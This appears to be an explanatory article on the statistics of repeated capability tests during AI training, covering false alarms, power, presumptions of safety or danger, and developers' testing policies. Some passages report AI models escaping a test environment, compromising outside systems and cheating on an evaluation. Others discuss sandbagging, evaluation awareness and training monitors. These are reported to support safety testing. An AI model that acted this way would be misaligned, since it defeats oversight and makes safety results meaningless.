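# Repeated capability tests during AI training: false alarms, sequential statistics and the clinical-trial model

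## Checkpoints, capability thresholds and the two ways a test can be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, run these tests on new models and may also run them several times during training. After each test, they compare the result with a limit set in advance and decide whether to continue as planned. Any one test can be wrong by chance, and the more often a developer tests, the more likely at least one wrong result becomes. Medical statisticians met the same problem in clinical trials, where researchers look at accumulating results before the last patient has finished treatment. They addressed it with mathematical rules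 for repeated looks and independent committees that review the interim data. How well either approach suits AI training is much less settled.

### Testing a model that is still in training

Training a large model takes weeks or months. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and at intervals engineers save a copy of them, called a checkpoint. They do this partly so that they do not lose the whole run if hardware fails. A checkpoint is also a working model, so testers can ask it questions, connect it to software tools and score what it does.

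A checkpoint is useful to a statistician because it stays the same during a test. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) bases its theory on the assumption that the evaluator cannot retrain or alter the model while testing it. The model's success rate on a well-defined pool of tasks is then a single unknown number, which the test estimates. The next checkpoint is a different model with a different success rate. A look is one test of one checkpoint, after which the developer could decide to change course.

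Testing only the finished model before release would mostly be enough if the only worry were customers misusing the product and nobody stole the weights first, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that it is not enough for a model that pursues aims of its own, because training such a model and using it inside the company could already lead to a loss of control. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, likewise want the argument for a system's safety to cover training, evaluation and internal use as well as release.

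In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The harm did not depend on any customer using the models.

The other reason is lead time. Safeguards take months to build, so a developer who learns of a capability only on the last day of training has to either delay or go without them. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models capability testing as an early-warning system whose value depends on how soon it detects an approaching danger.

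### What a threshold sets off

A warning needs a level at which it counts. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company that makes the Claude models defined a capability threshold as a prespecified level of ability that signals a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a corresponding need to strengthen them. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model past that point required protections against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft of the weights by attackers other than states. (In the same document Anthropic also used the word "checkpoint" for a milestone of ability, namely doing software-engineering tasks of two to eight hours. That has nothing to do with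 a saved copy of the weights.)

The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on the developer and the year. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is looser. For each threshold, it lists the measures the company plans to take on its own and more ambitious ones that the company recommends to the whole industry but declines to commit to unilaterally.

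Not every threshold decision rests on testing a checkpoint. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research counts as met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. In November 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the threshold can be met by expectation alone. But a forecast does not have an error rate in the way a test does, so the statistics of repeated testing apply only to the thresholds that developers check by measurement.

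Measurement also needs a number, but developers write their thresholds in words. Somebody has to decide which score on which tasks corresponds to "significantly help", and that decision takes a good deal of judgement that isn't visible in the final number.

### Two hundred attempts and a 20% threshold

Suppose a developer has made that decision. It draws 200 tasks at random from a large pool of hacking tasks and gives the checkpoint one attempt at each. The developer counts a checkpoint as over the threshold if the checkpoint would succeed on more than 20% of the whole pool, but has to estimate that true success rate from the 200 results alone.

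Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, a claim that they keep unless the data contradict it strongly enough. Here the null hypothesis is that the true success rate is 20% or lower. If the rate is exactly 20%, the expected number of successes is 40, and chance typically moves the count by five or six in either direction. The developer therefore sets the alarm at 50 successes or more.

The error rates of this rule follow from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent attempts. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% has a 4.9% chance of 50 or more successes in 200 attempts. This is the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm about a model that has not crossed the threshold. It is highest at the 20% boundary and falls quickly below it, to under 0.1% for a model with a true rate of 15%.

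Power is the probability of an alarm when the model really is over the threshold, and it depends on how far over the model is. The power is 94.9% at a true rate of 30%, 53% at 25% and 17% at 22%. A developer using this rule would therefore miss a model with a true rate of 22% about five times in six. Anyone who says such a test has "95% power" should add that this is against a true rate of 30%.

The developer can increase the test's power by accepting more false alarms. If it lowers the cut-off from 50 successes to 45, the probability of an alarm at a true rate of 25% rises from 53% to 81%, and the false-alarm rate at 20% rises from 5% to 21%. It can also run more attempts, but distinguishing 25% from 20% with a 5% risk of each kind of error takes roughly 750, nearly four times as many. That is easy for a multiple-choice quiz, but may be infeasible for a task that occupies a software agent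 for hours or a trial with human volunteers.

All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the tasks are a random draw from the pool. Wu and colleagues stress the importance of random sampling, which makes the error rates valid whatever goes on inside the model, but only for the pool that the testers sampled. A test with five attempts at each of 40 tasks also yields 200 results, but a model that solves a task once will tend to solve it again. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.25, the variance of the count doubles, and the false-alarm rate of the 50-success rule rises from 5% to about 12%. The developer could not detect this increase from the score alone.

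### Below until shown otherwise, or above until shown otherwise

By choosing "20% or lower" as the null hypothesis, the developer presumed the model to be below the threshold until the evidence showed otherwise. The developer could instead presume the model to be above the threshold, using the null hypothesis that the true rate is 20% or higher, and reject that hypothesis only if the number of successes is low enough. With a limit of 30 successes, the probability of wrongly rejecting it is at most 4.3%. With a limit of 31, that maximum would exceed 5%.

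The dangerous error has also changed. Under the presumption of safety, it is a miss, in which the model is over the threshold but the test raises no alarm. Under the presumption of danger, it is a false clearance, in which the developer concludes that a model is below the threshold when it is above it. Unlike a miss, which at least on paper leaves open whether the model is over the threshold, a false clearance treats the question as settled.

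The table gives the probability of each outcome when the developer applies both rules to the same 200 attempts.

| True success rate | Alarm (50 or more successes) | Neither (31 to 49) | Clearance (30 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 45% | 55% |
| 20% | 5% | 91% | 4% |
| 22% | 17% | 82% | 1% |
| 25% | 53% | 47% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

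The presumption matters for results in the middle column. A count of 45 is an observed rate of 22.5%, which is above the threshold but raises no alarm. It isn't evidence of safety either, because a model with a true rate of 27% would score 45 or lower about one time in twelve. After this result, a developer that presumes safety continues training, while one that presumes danger adds safeguards. The drawback of presuming danger is that a model with a true rate of 15%, well below the threshold, would fail to earn clearance 45% of the time.

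Anthropic put the cautious presumption in writing in version 2.2 of its policy. The company committed to showing that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and if it could not, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It was later in a situation very like the middle column. The announcement of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. The company's models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. It applied the safeguards anyway. It also admitted that its uncertainty made for a weak case when it asked other companies and governments to act, a drawback of the cautious presumption that the arithmetic leaves out.

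Published evaluations often present "we found no evidence of the capability" as if it meant "the capability is absent". Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat absence as a claim that needs its own one-sided test against a stated rate, and derive a version of the test that can stop early. When they applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings were statistically underpowered, meaning that the evaluations had too few attempts to support conclusions at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

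### What a clean result rules out

The simplest negative finding is a score of zero. If a model's true success rate is p, it fails all n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is 5%. Any higher rate would give the model a greater than 95% chance of at least one success. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

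If a model fails all 200 attempts at a task, the test rules out success rates above about 1.5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one attempt succeeds, ruling out 1% takes 473 attempts. Such low rates matter when an attacker can run a model many times and recognise a good answer. In a thousand attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time will produce ten good answers on average.

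Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that clean results on existing safety tests are not worthless. AdvBench, for example, is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces harmful output either 1% or 0.5% of the time, seeing no harmful answers to all 520 requests cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of what they were. Even one harmful answer would favour the lower rate, since a model at 1% would be expected to give about five. If both rates are ten times lower, the same clean result barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence. Kaur compared eight test suites against this standard and found them adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

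Even 3,000 attempts without a success would only put an upper limit on the model's success rate over the tested pool, and would not show that the model cannot do the task. Wu and colleagues prove that testers who see only inputs and outputs cannot in general confirm that a model is "correct in every case", because they cannot tell a perfect model from one whose few errors are all in cases they did not test. To claim that a model can never do the task, a developer would need some knowledge of how it works inside.

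### Errors that more attempts do not remove

Everything so far concerns random error, the variation in results when a developer repeats a sound test on the same checkpoint. Random error shrinks with more attempts. Systematic error shifts every repetition in the same direction, so more attempts only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Tests record performance, although thresholds are about competence.

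Poor elicitation is the best-documented cause of the gap. Elicitation is whatever testers do to get a model's best performance, including wording the prompt, supplying software tools and training the model further. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. In the original evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws known as buffer overflows. A project called Naptime then built better supporting software around GPT-4 Turbo, and the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

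If those numbers applied to the running example, a developer using the original set-up would expect about 10 successes in 200 attempts, with a 95% upper bound of about 8% on the success rate. That is far below the clearance limit of 30, so the developer would clear the model on the basis of a test that looked rigorous. With the better set-up, the same weights succeed 71% of the time. The 4.3% limit on false clearances does not protect against this error, because it describes chance variation around the success rate that the set-up produces.

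Developers do make such mistakes. Looking back over the first year of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged in the public change log (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It may have been right, but the only way to find out is to repeat the tests with better elicitation and see whether the scores change.

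An early checkpoint may not yet follow instructions reliably, and the later stages of training, which teach a model to use tools and carry out long tasks, can quickly add a lot of usable ability. A low score halfway through may be accurate for that checkpoint and still mislead a developer who uses it to predict what the finished model can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its safety argument.

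The last cause is deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. A capability test depends on the model doing the task as well as it can, an assumption that *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) states explicitly. Balesni and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that deserves a "very high risk" rating for offensive hacking but receives "medium risk" because it held back during the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Extra attempts help very little here. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, and its behaviour follows from that policy, then hundreds of results carry no more information than the policy itself can convey.

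Some researchers propose training a model further on the dangerous task itself so that it can no longer hide its ability. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to work where people can supply good examples, as with known security flaws, and to fail where the model's skill exceeds anything its trainers can demonstrate. From this and the elicitation results, they conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. Taken literally, that would make every clearance unsound, but they allow an exception for misuse. There, testers need only get more out of the model than an attacker could, and a developer that holds the weights and can retrain the model has an advantage over most attackers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the more moderate claim that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful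 capability or behaviour". Anthropic's experience is consistent with this. In February 2026 it still judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be under its threshold for automating research work, but conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

Systematic error can also make scores too high. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation, and a score obtained by cheating overstates the skill the test is meant to measure. Test questions that leak into the training data have the same effect.

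Statistical corrections for repeated looks all adjust the cut-offs. In the running example, they might raise the alarm from 50 successes to 55 to make false alarms less likely over many checkpoints. But a checkpoint that scores 10 because its testers gave it poor tools won't set off the alarm at either cut-off. If the developer uses the same poor tools at every look, it will get a series of low scores, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

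## How often developers test models during training

How often a developer tests a model during training depends on what makes a test required. Developers have used four triggers: the amount of computing used, the time elapsed, the start of a new development stage, and a noticed jump in ability. Anyone can work out the number of tests in advance under the first two, but under the other two the number is up to the company. Between 2023 and 2026, the written rules moved from the first two triggers towards the other two.

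### Every doubling, every fourfold, every sixfold

Early rules measured training in effective compute, which is the computing used in a run scaled up to account for better algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy on severe risks, required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company would first fine-tune the model for the dangerous capability and then test it before and after adding safeguards. Each round of testing therefore included at least two comparisons for every kind of risk.

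Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and another every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The number of tests depends on how far the new run goes beyond the last model the company tested. The counts in the table include a test of the finished model.

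| Effective compute of the finished model, relative to the last tested one | Test at every doubling | Test at every fourfold increase | Test at every sixfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 times | 7 | 4 | 3 |

A rule to test every three months adds perhaps one or two tests to a training run that lasts weeks or months. Even the strictest of these rules results in fewer than ten tests per run.

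*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, preferred OpenAI's practice of testing at each doubling of compute to testing at each fourfold increase. It argued that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a model's risk could plausibly change within a threefold increase or less, before a fourfold rule calls for a test. The example gives this conclusion limited support, because an ability that takes a fivefold increase to emerge will be tested at least once during that increase on a fourfold schedule and at least twice on a doubling schedule. But if the fourfold schedule includes only one test in that period, it may come when the ability has barely appeared, and the next will not come until compute has quadrupled again.

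A bigger problem is that counting compute tracks the growth of large training runs. By 2025, OpenAI was updating its models more often and relying less on major new runs. A round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and an algorithm rewards successful attempts, can add a lot of usable ability without coming near a doubling of compute.

### From intervals to stages

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared three developers' policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically scheduled evaluations during training and before and after deployment. All three companies have since loosened or replaced their fixed testing intervals.

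Anthropic was the first developer to set a testing schedule. From October 2024, its policy required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed one, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute on risk-relevant tests, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The six-month interval replaced a three-month one and remained in version 2.2. Version 3.0, in February 2026, shifted the emphasis to Risk Reports, which the company planned to publish every three to six months. These reports cover the company's models as a group, and a short training run could begin and end between two of them. Anthropic has also tested more often than its policy required. For example, it tested several snapshots of Claude 4, and people disagree about how to interpret the repeated results.

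OpenAI made its change in April 2025, when it announced *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version relied on automated tests that it could run on frequent updates, alongside slower assessments by experts. It also distinguished two levels of danger, High and Critical. The framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches High, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A test during training therefore has its strongest consequences at Critical.

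By November 2026, OpenAI had added required safety reviews between the stages of a model's development. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which models train in isolated environments; internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. The rule therefore requires two reviews between the start of training and release, however much compute the run uses. OpenAI also evaluates models during the research stage, but the rule sets no minimum number of evaluations there.

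Numerical thresholds may be returning. On 1 December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. It is not yet clear how anyone would enforce the limits.

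Perplexity suits repeated testing because a developer can calculate it at any checkpoint from millions of words, which leaves almost no random error. It also changes smoothly, while scores on a test of 200 hacking tasks fluctuate. However, it can be a biased measure of practical ability, since a model can predict biology papers well and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, or the reverse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between AI laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI measured its published values on internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

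### Alert levels below the threshold

If a developer tests only occasionally, an alarm set at the capability threshold may come too late, because the model can cross the threshold between tests. To allow for this, Google DeepMind added "alert thresholds" to its framework in 2025. These are scores at which a model might reach the company's capability threshold before the next round of tests. Reaching one does not automatically stop a training run. According to the framework text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council then review and approve a response plan. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, tests were to raise a warning with a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, wider than the fourfold increase between tests.

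Developers have to choose the alert level and the testing interval together. The test in the previous section has its threshold at a true success rate of 20%. If a model's rate can rise by up to eight percentage points between tests, the developer has to react at a true rate of 12% to be sure of a warning before the model crosses the threshold. Testing twice as often might limit the rise to four points, so the developer could wait until 16%. But nobody knows the maximum rise beforehand, and a sudden jump in ability can exceed any buffer based on past growth.

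METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, starts with cheap preliminary tests and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds in addition to the hazardous ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three developers, gives similar advice for frontier models. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of assessment, from cheapest to most expensive. The first compares a new model with an older one already judged safe. The second checks for specific skills, such as laboratory technique, that experts think an attacker would need to cause serious harm. The third simulates large parts of an attack, for example by giving novices a long sequence of laboratory steps with and without the model's help.

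The Forum says developers deciding when to test should weigh how dangerous the capability is, how much larger the next model will be, and whether they could reverse a deployment, but it sets no interval. It recommends perplexity on scientific text as an early indicator during training, since an ordinary benchmark may provide little information about a model before fine-tuning. It also asks for analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty, but it does not specify a confidence level.

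One practice the Forum describes is to start with a subset of a benchmark and move to the full set if the first results come near an area of concern. The rule for moving on is an alert level with its own error rates. Suppose the developer gives the model 50 of its 200 tasks and runs the rest only after 10 or more successes (an observed rate of 20%). A model with a true rate of 25%, over the threshold, would stop at the first stage 16% of the time. Lowering the trigger to eight successes cuts that to under 5%, but a model with a true rate of 15%, safely under the threshold, would then go on to the full test 48% of the time instead of 21%. The lower trigger is probably better here because a false alarm leads to only 150 more attempts, but the tradeoff changes when the second stage is a trial with human volunteers.

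### What the European Union asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during training. They run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that they set themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development, and complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. They also have to define measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that tests failed to bring out a model's full capabilities.

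A company can meet the duty by testing a model twice during a training run or twenty times, since it chooses the triggers. The six-month interval in the Code applies to models already on the market. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies its risk processes to models the company has deployed externally and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, to some that it uses internally. This mostly excludes unfinished checkpoints that nobody uses for practical work.

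### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

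OpenAI applied the presumption of danger here, treating a result like those in the middle column of the 200-attempt example as an alarm. The announcement gives the decision and the two kinds of evidence but no score, so an outsider can't tell how close the decision was.

On 1 September, the company judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company had begun taking precautions 25 days earlier because Astra might meet it. But one confirmed case is little evidence of how often such a rule would raise false alarms.

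The September evidence came partly from benchmarks and partly from experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because some of the material might have leaked into the training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The text gives no confidence intervals for these results, and scores on a test of only 20 flaws can vary widely by chance. If a model exploits 10 of 20, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 27% to 73%.

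The case rested on the expert-led work rather than on that margin. In that work, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that took control of the computer underneath. One such success shows that the ability exists, at least for that target, and sampling error hardly matters. It still takes judgement to decide whether the result meets the wording of the threshold, such as whether these targets amount to "many" critical systems. If the experts had found no attack, that would have been much weaker evidence that the ability was absent, because it would have depended on how hard they had looked.

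### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI applies the same burden of proof, with a much shorter deadline, to what its models do during training. It set out the rule on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators with more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

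In OpenAI's own wording, people have to pause the process, though some press accounts made this sound more automatic. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company halts the process immediately once the half-hour is up. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and since 7 August all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

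These alerts concern behaviour, so an alert doesn't show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Still, false alarms add up with repeated checks, and this matters far more here than under any rule that schedules tests by compute. If the first detector wrongly flagged one token in a million, it would raise 10,000 false flags over a run that generates 10 billion tokens, which is presumably why OpenAI puts several automated stages between the detector and the people on call. If those stages dismissed 99% of the false flags, 100 would be left.

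The default to pausing makes sense because wrongly pausing does less harm than wrongly continuing. An interrupted activity can resume in an hour, whereas Astra's restrictions held up work for weeks. But "conclusively" is a hard standard for tired staff to meet in the middle of the night, and the rule will work only if they feel free to pause an expensive run on a doubtful alert. The announcement gives no count of such pauses.

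### Safety cases and misalignment flags

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed extending the burden of proof to the whole run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous for AI.

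The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with specific thresholds that block further progress. They should also use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own containment systems and find gaps. Live monitoring should have high recall, catching most real problems even if it raises more false alarms. An alert should be able to pause the affected run automatically, which would go further than the August rule.

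In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the guidelines far better than current practice, though not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. The guidelines require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management holds the veto. He also wanted a misaligned attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. Counting attempts would also give an earlier and steadier statistical signal, because they are more common than successes.

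By December, OpenAI was using such counts to manage its training runs. Its account of its alignment measurements describes tracking misalignment flags across training steps, the small updates to a model's weights, to spot emerging behaviour and relapses. The flags inform decisions to continue, modify or pause a run. Of these companies' published accounts, this one comes closest to describing continuous monitoring that affects training decisions. Outside assessors now also have access to some of OpenAI's checkpoints. The company acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take prolonged observation to appear, and that what it sees depends on the tasks the models happen to encounter. It does not state what level of flags would lead it to pause a run.

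OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 December describe thresholds, alerts and pauses, but give no false-alarm rate for a single test or for a whole training run. The compute rules of 2023 and 2024, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the EU Code also give no run-wide rate, and express their margins in multiples of compute, in months or in words. To state a run-wide rate, a developer would first have to decide how many times to test the model during training, and the rules written since 2025 mostly don't specify that number.

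## How errors add up over many checkpoints

The chance of at least one false alarm during a training run depends on the number of looks, the false-alarm rate of each look and, to a large extent, whether errors at different looks tend to happen together. If a model stays at the threshold throughout a run and each of ten looks has a 5% false-alarm rate, that chance can be anywhere from 5%, if the errors always happen together, to 50%, if no two ever do.

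### Fresh attempts and accumulating data

The simplest case is independence. Suppose the model's true success rate stays exactly at the threshold, so that every alarm is false, and the developer draws new tasks for each checkpoint. If the false-alarm rate at one look is α, the probability of no false alarm at that look is 1 − α, and the probability of getting through K independent looks without one is (1 − α)ᴷ. The run-wide false-alarm rate is the remainder:

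1 − (1 − α)ᴷ

At α = 5% and K = 5 this gives 22.6%. *Experimentwise Error Rate*, an online statistics tutorial, uses the same example. The table compares it with a well-known result from clinical trials, where researchers analyze data from the same growing set of patients several times.

| Number of looks at the 5% level | Fresh attempts at every look | Repeated looks at accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
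| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the clinical-trial figures in 1969. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces their values for 10, 20 and 100 looks, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the 14% figure for five looks. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025), the result reached ordinary doctors through a two-page note that McPherson published in 1974.

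The trial figures are lower because the looks share data. If a trial has ten evenly spaced looks, 90% of the patients in the tenth analysis were also in the ninth. A lucky streak among the early patients affects every later analysis, and if the ninth analysis was unremarkable, the tenth probably will be too. The correlation between the test results at looks i and j, where i is the earlier look, is the square root of i/j, which is 0.95 for looks nine and ten. Each new look therefore adds only a little to the overall chance of error.

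Checkpoint tests in a training run have no such overlap. The 200 attempts at checkpoint nine tested a different model from the one at checkpoint ten, so the developer can't simply add them to the new results. With fresh tasks, the random error at each checkpoint is independent of the errors at earlier ones, which is why the middle column climbs so much faster.

People easily confuse the two columns or misremember them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the main reporting standard for randomised trials, puts the false-positive rate for five interim analyses at close to 19%, but in Pocock's table that is the rate for ten looks. The rate also depends on the type of data. Ludbrook's version includes yes-or-no outcomes from matched pairs of patients, with a test after every pair, and the rate after ten looks is only 5.5%. The first five of those tests cannot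 reach significance, because even five identical outcomes in a row are not rare enough.

Trial organisers were once as informal about checking results repeatedly as AI developers are now. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 investigators had analysed results while their trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Why 40% is a worst case

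The 40% figure for ten looks applies to a model that stays exactly at the threshold for the whole run. Most checkpoints are well below the threshold, where the cut-off affects the error rate more than the number of looks does.

A developer might naturally raise an alarm whenever the observed success rate reaches the 20% threshold, or 40 successes in 200 attempts. If the model's true rate is 15%, this rule raises a false alarm at about 3.4% of looks, and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten looks is about 29%. With the cut-off at 50 successes, the same model sets off an alarm about once in 6,600 looks, and the probability over ten looks falls to around 0.15%, nearly 200 times lower.

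The natural rule performs even worse near the threshold. When the true rate is exactly 20%, it raises an alarm 53% of the time, because it compares the observed rate with the threshold and leaves no margin for chance.

A model that improves during training has few checkpoints at success rates where false alarms are likely. Suppose its true success rate rises in equal steps from 2% at the first of ten checkpoints to 20% at the last. With the 50-success rule, the false-alarm rate is 4.9% at the last checkpoint, 0.8% at the ninth and 0.07% at the eighth. The rate for the whole run is just under 6%, and most of it comes from the last checkpoint.

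A developer still can't promise 6% in advance because it doesn't know the true rates, so any guarantee has to hold for the worst case. The worst case is realistic in some runs, such as when ability levels off just under the threshold or the developer deliberately keeps it there.

### Three policies for the same ten results

So far, a single alarm has counted as an error. But a developer has to turn ten results into a decision, and the accumulated error depends on the policy for doing so. The table applies three policies to the running example, with an alarm at 50 or more successes and a clearance at 30 or fewer. In each row, the model's true rate is constant and every look uses fresh tasks. A true rate of exactly 20% is the limiting case for both kinds of error.

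| Policy | True success rate | Error | One look | Ten looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on any alarm | 20% | False alarm | 4.9% | 40% |
| Require clearance of every checkpoint | 10% | Holding back a safe model | 1% | 9% |
| Require clearance of every checkpoint | 15% | Holding back a safe model | 45% | 99.7% |
| Accept any one clearance | 20% | False clearance | 4.3% | 36% |

A developer that acts on any alarm accumulates false alarms, but it is also much less likely to miss a dangerous model. At a true rate of 25%, one test triggers an alarm 53% of the time, and three tests of models with that ability trigger at least one 90% of the time. This policy is reasonable when the response to an alarm is easy, such as running a larger repeat test, but disruptive if every alarm pauses a training run.

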